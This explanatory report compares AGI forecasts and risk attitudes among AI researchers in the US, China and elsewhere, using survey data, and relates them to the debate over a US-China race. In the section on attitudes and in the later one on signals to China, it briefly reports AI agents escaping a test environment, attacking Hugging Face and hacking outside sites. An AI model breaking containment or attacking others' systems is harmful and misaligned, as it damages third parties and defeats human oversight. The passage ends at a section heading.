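# How AI researchers in different countries regard artificial general intelligence, and what this means for a race to build it

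## What an attitude to AGI consists of, and how it could affect a race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. AI researchers disagree about when it will arrive and how dangerous it would be, and surveys and interviews suggest that their views vary by country. These differences have become a political matter because much of the American debate over slowing AI down depends on guesses about what people in China want.

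In September 2026 one argument came up again and again in that debate. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sets it out in four steps:

1. America must slow AI development before somebody there builds a machine that people cannot control.
2. America cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not.
4. So America cannot.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that a pause was impossible "because the Chinese won't pause". The remark appears in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes talks between the two governments. A week later the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium for the same reason.

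The argument is valid, and its conclusion follows from the two middle steps alone, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute one of them. One step, that America cannot slow down by itself, is a claim about how long its lead is and how bad losing it would be. The other, that China will not slow down, is a forecast of behaviour. It rests partly on claims about belief: whether Chinese leaders think the danger is real, whether Chinese companies are aiming at AGI at all, and what both expect the Americans to do. These beliefs don't settle the forecast, since a government that took the danger seriously might still press on for fear of coming second.

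"Will not" is also ambiguous. It can mean that China will carry on whatever America does, or that it will do so for as long as America does. Only the first reading rules out a joint slowdown. The Center for American Progress observes that Bessent's remark assumed Beijing would not work with others on governing AI. Chinese cooperation might therefore change his answer, or perhaps nothing would.

People who rely on the argument often know little about this part of it. Thompson kept meeting well-informed people in the AI industry who told him they were not experts on China, then defended a strategy that depended on a view of China. The dozen specialists he consulted disagreed with one another. For a long time, several commentators insisted that China was not seriously pursuing AGI. Their confidence weakened after a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that the founder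 of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, was committed to building it. Others reject the argument outright, including the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin, who calls it "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

### What the words mean

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that the Trump administration uses the word for AI in general. The "superintelligence" dialogue with China that Bessent described in November 2026 therefore includes the testing of any advanced model before its release.

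Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. If this made AI's abilities rise very fast, it would be called an intelligence explosion. Writers looking at much the same facts disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, the American company he heads. In the same month, the Center for American Progress used the term only for a model that improves itself autonomously, which it expected in the near future.

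Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has pointed out that the phrase has many different meanings in Chinese sources. A Chinese official who worries about "control" may therefore not mean the same thing as an American safety researcher.

A race is competition in which each side goes faster, or takes less care, because it fears the other will get there first. Heavy spending on both sides is not enough to make one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) collects many examples of racing talk, including a US commission's advice that Congress fund a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, but concludes that no race to AGI was under way. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) objects that the word obscures differences between the two countries' aims. Both pieces came out before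 the alarm of September 2026, and "race" may be a more accurate description now. Because fear is part of the definition, a mistaken belief about the other side is enough to start a race.

### Four beliefs in one attitude

An attitude to AGI consists of beliefs about when it will come, how good or bad it will be overall, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and whether development should slow down. A person's view on one of these questions is a poor guide to their views on the others, so dividing people or whole countries into those who welcome AGI and those who fear it hides important differences.

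A survey respondent who expects AGI within ten years might give a 70% chance to a very good outcome, 18% to little change either way, and 12% to a catastrophe. If we score those outcomes at +100, 0 and −100, her overall view of AGI comes to 70 − 12 = +58. A colleague who thinks the subject is overblown might give 10%, 88% and 2%, for a total of +8. She would appear more positive than he does on a survey question about how good AGI will be, but also more worried on a question about catastrophe, which she considers six times as likely as he does. Her total also depends on how much weight she puts on disaster. If she counts a catastrophe as −1,000, because it might mean the end of humanity, the same probabilities give 70 − 120 = −50, and she would say that AGI is bad overall.

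Her view on slowing down depends on further estimates, including how careful she thinks a rival would be. Under the first scoring, suppose she thinks that two extra years of safety work everywhere would cut the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 8% and add the difference to the chance of a very good outcome. Her total would rise from +58 to 74 − 8 = +66, so she would support the slowdown unless she thought that waiting two years for new medicines would subtract more than eight points. Now suppose that only her own country slows, and that a rival she considers less careful builds AGI first, with a 15% chance of catastrophe and a 67% chance of a very good outcome. Her total would fall to +52, below the original +58, and she would oppose slowing down.

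Amodei has both high hopes and strong fears. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He also thinks that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could become capable of taking over the entire internet. He bases this worry on an incident in the summer of 2026, when agents at OpenAI, a rival company, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared AI long before he wanted to slow its development. He was working on AI's risks by 2016, but he thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of that time.

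Support for slowing AI development also comes in degrees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports slowing but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, whereas Amodei hopes an extra year or two would help a great deal. Both men would give the same answer to a survey that asked only whether AI development should slow.

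### Which country a researcher belongs to

A researcher who studied in Beijing and works in California counts as Chinese by place of study, American by place of work, and either one by nationality, depending on whether she has changed her citizenship.

Surveys have to choose how to assign researchers to countries. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early international survey, found that respondents from Asia expected machines to outperform human workers decades sooner than North Americans did. It used the location of a respondent's first degree as a proxy for country of origin, and many of its "Asian" respondents were studying or working outside Asia. MacroPolo (2019), a research group that counted AI talent, also started from the first degree but used the location of the high school when it could find it, and called these measures imperfect. Someone who was born in China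 and moved to America for university at eighteen would count as American by first degree but Chinese by high school.

There are enough Chinese researchers at American organisations to change the result of a race. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Most also stay in the country. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 Chinese researchers who were at American organisations in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States and ten had returned to China.

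The best measure depends on the question. Place of study is useful for examining whether schooling or culture shapes what people expect of AI. For a race, place of work matters more, because that is where researchers contribute their labour and where their complaints might reach somebody in charge. Nationality affects visas and whom a government will trust with secrets. If "Chinese researchers" means people who took their first degrees in China, a finding that they are hopeful may describe many people in California, which makes it weaker evidence about the laboratories in Beijing and Hangzhou.

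Some of the evidence is second-hand. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports widespread scepticism in China about an intelligence explosion, but this comes from interviewees who had had contact with Chinese research communities, and the paper describes its international comparisons as speculative.

### How researchers' attitudes can reach a race

To affect whether countries race, researchers have to reach the people who decide, and the most direct way is to tell the government. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. But governments also listen to other people. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr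 Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement as part of a story that benefits the people who tell it. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that when calls for a slowdown came in September 2026, Trump consulted the head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and argued that regulation would help China. Officials may also believe the researchers and race anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

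Companies don't need an official's consent for their internal decisions. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees, whether or not anyone else did so. This was the first part of a three-part plan and the only part one company could carry out alone, because limiting the rate of progress requires the other companies to take part, and then other countries. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compares the position of Anthropic and OpenAI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both companies also had a financial reason not to slow down. They were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week their leaders called for restraint.

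A researcher who cannot change a company can leave it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and the post drew 170 million views. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but he stayed. Noah Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, lists earlier departures over safety, starting with Geoffrey Hinton's exit from Google in 2023, that had far less effect, and he admits he cannot tell why. An employer can usually fill the post, and may well fill it with someone less worried, which would leave the company's staff slightly more comfortable with racing than before. Refusing a job offer can also put pressure on a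 company, and does not depend on wide publicity. Amodei, who has an obvious stake in the matter, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices.

What researchers say and do at home can also send a signal abroad. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by the Center for American Progress, thinks America could influence China a great deal simply by showing honestly what it has observed and what it is doing about it. For that to work, Beijing has to believe what it sees. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by condemning "fearmongering", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had given them material for this criticism by asking for cooperation with China while also calling for continued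 limits on the chips it can buy. In Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Chinese analysts attributed the executives' appeals to commercial interest and pointed out that the same companies were speeding up in every area.

This suspicion predates the essay. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, says in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". An act that requires a sacrifice is harder to dismiss than an essay, and Lifland makes a similar argument for an early American pause, saying it would "signal seriousness to China". The closest to such a pause so far was in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training their new models after finding that internal models had hacked outside sites. They largely resumed training after strengthening their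 safeguards.

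## International surveys of AI researchers

Since 2012, several groups have asked AI researchers around the world when machines will match people and whether the result will be good. The groups wanted a forecast from the whole field, and regional differences were a by-product. An advantage of these surveys over national ones for comparing countries is that everybody answered the same questions.

Most international surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead of AGI, and they define it in different ways. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined it as a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Surveys conducted in 2016 and 2023 used a stricter definition, under which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A 2019 survey asked about machines that could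 do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Comparing predicted dates across surveys is therefore risky, and comparing regions within one survey is safer.

### A Greek group in 2013

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 replied. The first group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many were critical of grand claims about progress. The second had attended conferences on AGI and its risks. The third consisted of the 100 most cited living authors in AI. The fourth, and the only national group, consisted of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.

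| Group | Replies | Year of a 10% / 50% / 90% chance of HLMI (medians) | Good or extremely good (mean) | Bad or extremely bad (mean) | Extremely bad alone (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 / 2048 / 2080 | 41% | 35% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 / 2040 / 2065 | 53% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 / 2050 / 2093 | 61% | 19% | 6% |
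| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 / 2050 / 2070 | 60% | 21% | 8% |

The Greek researchers were the most hopeful, but the most cited authors, many of them American, gave almost the same answers. Both groups differed more from the people who went to the conferences than from each other. The Greeks were a quarter as afraid of an existential catastrophe as people at the AGI conferences, but the reason may be less their nationality than that people who worry about AGI go to conferences about it.

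The Greek figures also rest on 26 replies, from a tenth of the association's members. People who think the subject is confused may not bother to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told the organisers that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people in the philosophy and most-cited groups who had not replied, and got three more answers, too few to show whether non-respondents held different views. They could not do this for the Greeks, because they had written to a mailing list and didn't know who had answered.

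### The gap in dates

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the widest regional gap in forecasts among these surveys. In 2016 Katja Grace and her co-authors contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took it in North America. The medians for China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, were 28 and 76 years.

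These medians are the years at which each region's average forecast reached 50%, not the middle answers of its respondents. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves by region. The gap between regions remained after controlling for citations, seniority, gender and question wording. With these controls, North Americans' dates were nearly three times as far away as those of people who had studied in Asia, and Europeans' were about 1.7 times as far.

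On some questions, however, the gap was very small. Both the Asian and the North American group expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in a little over ten years. The Asian group expected this in 10 years for shop assistants and 31 for surgeons, while the North American group expected it in 20 and 41. Europeans expected the automation of AI research soonest, in 80 years, compared with 109 for the Asian group and 124 for the North American group. If the Asian group had a general habit of giving early dates, it would have given an earlier date for truck drivers too.

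The answers are also hard to reconcile. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, but not to be capable of every job for 104 years. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, asking about "jobs" instead of "tasks" moved the Asian forecast by 74 years, more than the 44-year gap between Asia and North America.

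Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found a gap in the same direction, but with much weaker evidence. In 2019 they wrote to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences and received 524 replies (20%), of which 289 contained usable forecasts of HLMI. People who had studied in Asia again gave earlier dates than North Americans. The paper reports a difference of 49%, although its regression coefficient of −0.47, on a logarithmic scale, implies about 38%.

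Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites this result to mention that it would not be statistically significant after Holm's correction, an adjustment for testing many possible explanations at once. Their fullest model has more than a dozen variables, and with that many, one will often look significant by chance. They also went back to the people who had answered in 2016, but could match only 49 of them. Researchers who had studied in Asia made up 14% of those who replied again and 29% of those who didn't, so this follow-up is weak evidence about regional differences.

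In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed a much larger group for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues in 2022, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the rest.

The gap between forecasts from Asia and those from other regions probably narrowed between 2016 and 2023, though by less than the drop from 44 years to 11 suggests. The 44-year gap was between Asia and North America alone. The 11-year gap was between Asia and all other regions combined, including Europe, whose forecasts in 2016 had fallen between those of Asia and North America. Forecasts also became shorter overall, with the whole sample putting HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023, which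 left less room for disagreement.

Question wording again mattered more than region. In 2023, half the respondents estimated the years by which HLMI would reach given probabilities, and their combined forecast was 17 years. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI by fixed years, and their combined forecast was 34 years. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

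All of these forecasts are now out of date. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came three years later, in November 2026.

The field as a whole has moved towards the earlier dates. Its 2023 forecast for HLMI was 2047, almost the same as the 2016 forecast from respondents who had studied in Asia. Those who had studied in North America had forecast 2090. The Asian group's forecast looks better today, but that is no reason to trust its judgement of the dangers. The 11-year gap from 2023 may no longer exist, because researchers everywhere have since had to rethink their dates.

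### More hopeful and more afraid

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to suppose that HLMI would exist one day and to divide 100% among five possible results for humanity. These are the median answers by place of first degree:

| Place of first degree | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
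| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% |

Respondents who had studied in Asia seem more hopeful here, but taken at face value, their answers to a separate question suggest they were also more afraid. Asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, they gave a median of 10%, while the North American and European medians were both 5%.

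Both can be true because someone who expects HLMI to transform the world can give more weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Across the whole survey, 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremes. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

The same medians could also come from a divided group. Suppose that five researchers answer as follows:

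| Researcher | Extremely good outcome | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 15% |
| C | 15% | 2% |
| D | 30% | 10% |
| E | 50% | 1% |

The group's medians are 15% and 10%, but no researcher in it gave both answers, and the most hopeful researcher is the least afraid. A median is the middle answer to one question, and a different person may give it for each question. This is also why the Asian medians in the survey add up to 80% instead of 100%.

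A median can also double even if hardly anyone changes their mind, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 51 out of 100 researchers say 5% and 49 say 10%, the median is 5%. If two of them switch from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, although the average rises only from 7.45% to 7.55%.

Other differences between respondents were about as large as the regional one. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave extinction a median probability of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. Wording had a similar effect. The median was 5% when the question was about "future AI advances" causing extinction, but 10% when it was about people's inability to control AI causing extinction, even though this is only one way AI advances could do so.

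The only evidence that researchers who studied in Asia are more afraid is therefore a gap on the extinction question, with no matching gap in the "extremely bad" column. It is safer to conclude that they were no less afraid than the others, which still counts against the idea that researchers from Asia are hopeful because they have not noticed the danger.

Grace and colleagues also asked which pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Respondents were asked to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so their answers do not show how many would support a unilateral slowdown.

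### What "Asia" hides

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the 2019 survey's answers on governance and where its respondents worked. About 39% had taken their first degree in Asia, but only 12% worked there. For North America, the figures were 27% and 54%. More than two-thirds of those with a first degree from Asia therefore worked elsewhere, even if everyone working in Asia had also taken their first degree there.

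Hardly any of the researchers surveyed worked in China. One question, about trust in the American or the Chinese military, went only to people doing research in the United States or China, and ten of the 126 answers came from China. The international surveys therefore reveal very little about the people who would build a Chinese AGI, though surveys run inside China can help fill this gap.

"Asia" also combines countries whose researchers may disagree. The 2019 survey asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage the risks of US-China competition over AI, on a scale from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). The 47 respondents who had studied in Asia averaged 1.84, almost the same as the North Americans' 1.86. But the 17 of them who had studied in China averaged 2.26, so the other 30 must have averaged about 1.6, the same as the Europeans. The Chinese graduates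 may therefore have been more concerned about the competition than any other group, though the regional average doesn't show it. This is only weak evidence, because there were just 17 of them and the difference between their average and the American graduates' 1.90 was not statistically significant.

Other differences in the answers do not fit on a scale from optimism to pessimism. Chinese graduates gave an average of 2.53 to making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, and American graduates gave 2.19. But Chinese graduates gave 2.10 to preventing AI-assisted surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties, while American graduates gave 2.50. Each average comes from about 25 or 30 people.

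The surveys also miss researchers who seldom publish. Zhang and colleagues note that their sample, drawn from two academic conferences, may underrepresent people in industry who work on products. This matters for a race because companies are doing much of the work on AGI and have reasons to keep it secret.

### Whom researchers trust with AI

The governance part of the 2019 survey also asked respondents to imagine that an organisation could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI, and to rate how much they trusted it to act in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Zhang and colleagues wrote to 3,030 researchers, including the people from 2016 whom they contacted again, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire.

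Respondents most trusted non-governmental scientific associations and a hypothetical intergovernmental research organisation modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Both scored above 2, while the European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Of the companies, respondents trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft most. They had little trust in Facebook, the Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, or national armed forces. Researchers in the United States gave the American military 0.73, less than half the 1.56 that the American public had given it a year earlier. According to the paper, the bodies that researchers trusted most had only a small part in developing or managing AI.

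Trust varied with where respondents had studied. American graduates gave Chinese technology companies an average of 0.46, which falls between "no trust at all" and "not too much trust". They also trusted the Chinese government and military significantly less than Chinese graduates did. Chinese graduates gave both Chinese and Western companies averages above 1, and they trusted Western companies more than American graduates did.

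In 2019, many American graduates seem to have distrusted Chinese companies, and distrust of a rival is a reason to oppose slowing down unless the rival does too. Chinese graduates had greater trust in Western companies, but this is weaker evidence about opinion in China because so few respondents worked there.

### Surveys that ask about worries instead of dates

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think the 2023 survey asked the wrong questions. In their view, asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as experts on the future, hides how uncertain they are, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. In the summer of 2024 they ran their own survey, inviting 99,516 researchers who had written AI papers. About 7.6% started it, and the analysis covers 4,260 responses.

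These researchers were mostly positive about AI. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks. When asked to write down their biggest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control and in line with human values. Malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were more common answers.

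O'Donovan and colleagues offer the 3% figure as a corrective to AI safety research's focus on long-term, speculative risks. But it does not contradict the 2023 survey, in which 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The 3% figure comes from a question about what worries researchers most, which doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher can think that extinction has a 10% chance and still be more worried about fake videos, which are already here.

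The survey also asked whether AGI was inevitable, without defining it or mentioning a date. About 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or loss of control as their main worry (5% against 1%), and more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, which found a similar mixture of fear and enthusiasm. It classed 41% as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

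A smaller 2025 survey covered 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of them thought that scaling up the AI methods of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. O'Donovan and colleagues do not break these results down by country, so it is unclear from their account whether Chinese and American members disagreed.

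The 2024 survey could do more to answer that question, because it recorded where people worked. Of the 3,765 respondents who named a country, 25% worked in the United States (about 940 people), 11% in Britain and 8% in China (about 300). Those numbers are large enough for a useful comparison between the United States and China, although the questionnaire was available only in English. The paper does not include that comparison. It compares only researchers in Britain with the rest, and reports no substantial differences on any major issue.

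## Chinese scientists in surveys and in public

The international surveys included very few AI researchers in China. Three surveys conducted there between 2021 and 2024 drew about 2,600 responses, but most came from people outside AI research. Several senior Chinese scientists have described what they fear from AGI and what they would do about it in speeches, papers and open letters. Some of them advise the government, so their opinions could affect a race to build AGI even if few of their colleagues share them.

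### Whether strong AI is possible and desirable

The earliest of the three surveys ran from May to July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Yi Zeng and Kang Sun reported it in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who often speaks about AI's dangers. He and Sun asked about "strong AI", by which they meant AGI and superintelligence together. They put the questionnaire online for anyone to answer and shared it on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. Of the 1,032 people who gave valid answers, 14% were AI scholars and 15% worked in AI research and development. Most of the others were scientists in other fields or worked in other professions.

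More than 76% of respondents thought strong AI was possible, 77% thought people should develop it, and 68% thought it would pose an existential risk to humanity. The last two figures add up to 145%, so at least 45% of respondents held both views, provided that nearly everyone answered both questions. The results were similar among 63 respondents who held fellowships or similar honours from Chinese scientific bodies. Their percentages correspond to 49 people who favoured developing strong AI and 44 who saw an existential risk, so at least 30 held both views.

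Respondents who described the benefits wrote mostly about productivity, with machines taking over mental and repetitive work. They also hoped for an easier life, machines that would do dangerous jobs, and exploration of the unknown. The risk they described most often was that nobody could control strong AI. Many worried about unemployment and inequality, and some about "machine tyranny".

Some respondents who said strong AI could not be built may have meant that it should not be, so the survey separates the two questions less clearly than its title suggests. Some of them gave technical reasons, such as the complexity of the brain or the inability of machines to have consciousness and emotions. Others cited risks, ethics and public opinion, which are reasons not to build strong AI but don't make it impossible. Support for development also varied by field, with only 35 of the 55 scholars in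 the humanities and social sciences in favour. People who worked in AI were more supportive than everyone else and less inclined to see an existential risk, but they and other natural scientists were also more likely than the rest to say that strong AI would never exist.

The most popular date for strong AI was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun conclude that Chinese respondents expected it somewhat later than researchers elsewhere, because about 89% of their respondents chose "after 2120" or an earlier date, while a foreign survey had put the 90% mark at around 2109. But "after 2120" has no end, so the 89% is everyone who gave a date. The most popular date, 2050, is close to the 2016 forecast from researchers who had studied in Asia, who expected HLMI by about 2046. Hardly anyone expected it soon. When Zeng and Sun asked the honoured scientists how far AI that adapts to its surroundings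 would get by 2030, three said the human level and 13 said no further than the level of a fruit fly.

### A pause and mandatory rules

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Zeng signed it, and by 4 April that year he and three colleagues had surveyed 566 people across China about it, using an anonymous online questionnaire. According to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), 27.4% supported the pause and another 5.65% wanted a six-month pause on all research into large models. About 31% were opposed, and 30% did not believe a pause would have any effect.

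The same people agreed far more about rules, with about 91% saying that an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model that provides services to society. This is weaker evidence of caution than it looks, because the question did not specify any rules or mention any drawbacks, whereas a pause would have stopped work that some respondents were doing. Among those who worked on large models (perhaps 70 people, judging by the percentages), 46% opposed the pause and 27% supported some version of it, but 81% backed mandatory rules. Henshall's (2023) profile of Zeng for *TIME* presents the 91% as a finding about the Chinese public, but the respondents were volunteers, many of them from the AI field.

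The people who rejected the pause had different reasons. Some thought large models would do more good than harm, or that governance could develop alongside them. Others thought that nobody would really stop. A third group thought a pause was unnecessary because the models were overrated and unlikely ever to lead to real intelligence. People who reject a pause may therefore be enthusiastic about AGI or may not believe in it, and only the enthusiasts have a reason to race to build it.

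### Students at two leading universities

*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China. Corvino and Li recruited respondents through online forums open only to current students and paid each a small sum. Students of any subject could take part, so the results reflect the views of a future elite rather than those of the AI research community.

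About 80% of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7% disagreed. Only 17% were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% were not. When Corvino and Li asked for the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

American adults also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question in 2023, so that ranking is weak evidence about China in particular. The students did see risks in AI. When asked which concerned them most, 27% put surveillance and loss of privacy first, and existential risk was the second most common first choice. They may also have worried more than Americans about AI's effects on their daily lives. About 31% said they were concerned, while 72% of the American adults said they worried little or not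 at all. The two groups differed most clearly over extinction. In a poll by the company YouGov, 44% of American adults said AI was at least somewhat likely to cause it.

Half of the students thought AI would one day be more intelligent than people, and a third disagreed. Corvino and Li compare this with Zeng and Sun's survey, but they misread one of its figures and report that around 90% expected strong AI only after 2120.

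These answers need some caution because respondents gave their WeChat identities to receive payment. Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of the authorities may have led some to give politically acceptable answers. The risk is greatest for the two political questions, where majorities agreed with official policy: 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% doubted that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. But support for regulation was also high in American polls, so fear need not be the explanation.

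### Comparing the answers on a pause

Corvino and Li set their result on a pause beside two American polls, by YouGov and Rethink Priorities, and the survey by Zeng's group:

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng's group | April 2023 | 566 volunteers in China | At least six months for systems stronger than GPT-4, or six months for all large-model research | 33% | 31% (another 30% thought it would have no effect) |
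| YouGov | 2023 | American adults | A pause on certain kinds of AI development | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities | Published May 2023 | American adults | The open letter's pause, with a mention that "some" technology leaders had signed | 51% | 25% |
| Corvino and Li | April 2024 | 1,028 students in Beijing | At least six months for large-scale AI systems, worldwide | 35% | 43% |

The American figures, as Corvino and Li report them, have no category for people who thought a pause would not work. Zeng's group offered that answer, and 30% of respondents chose it. If those respondents had had to choose between support and opposition, support in China could have been anywhere from 33% to 63%, and the top of that range is higher than support in either American poll.

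The student survey gives better evidence of a difference, because it did not offer that answer and still found more opposition than support. The word "worldwide" should also have made a pause more attractive to anyone whose main worry was falling behind America. But the students answered a year later than the Americans, when the letter was no longer news and people had grown used to stronger models, and they were young, highly educated and mostly male. The Rethink Priorities question may also have raised support by mentioning well-known backers. American adults probably favored a pause more than educated Chinese people did, but it is unclear by how much. In the 2023 international survey of AI researchers, about 35% preferred slower progress over the next five years, the same share as among the Beijing students. The question was different, but the match suggests that at least part of the gap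 is between the American public and people close to technology in any country.

Polls of the general public can mislead in the same way. In a 2022 Ipsos poll that Corvino and Li cite, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans said that AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Yet 54% of the AI researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' international survey, more of whom worked in the United States than in any other country, saw more benefits than risks. American researchers may well be more hopeful than the American public, so the 43-point gap between the two publics does not measure the gap between the two countries' researchers. The Chinese polls are also poor. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, reported finding none with a fully representative sample. In one, 63% of a mostly young group agreed that AI's development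 might lead to loss of control, but it was unclear what they took that to mean.

### What seven scientists fear and propose

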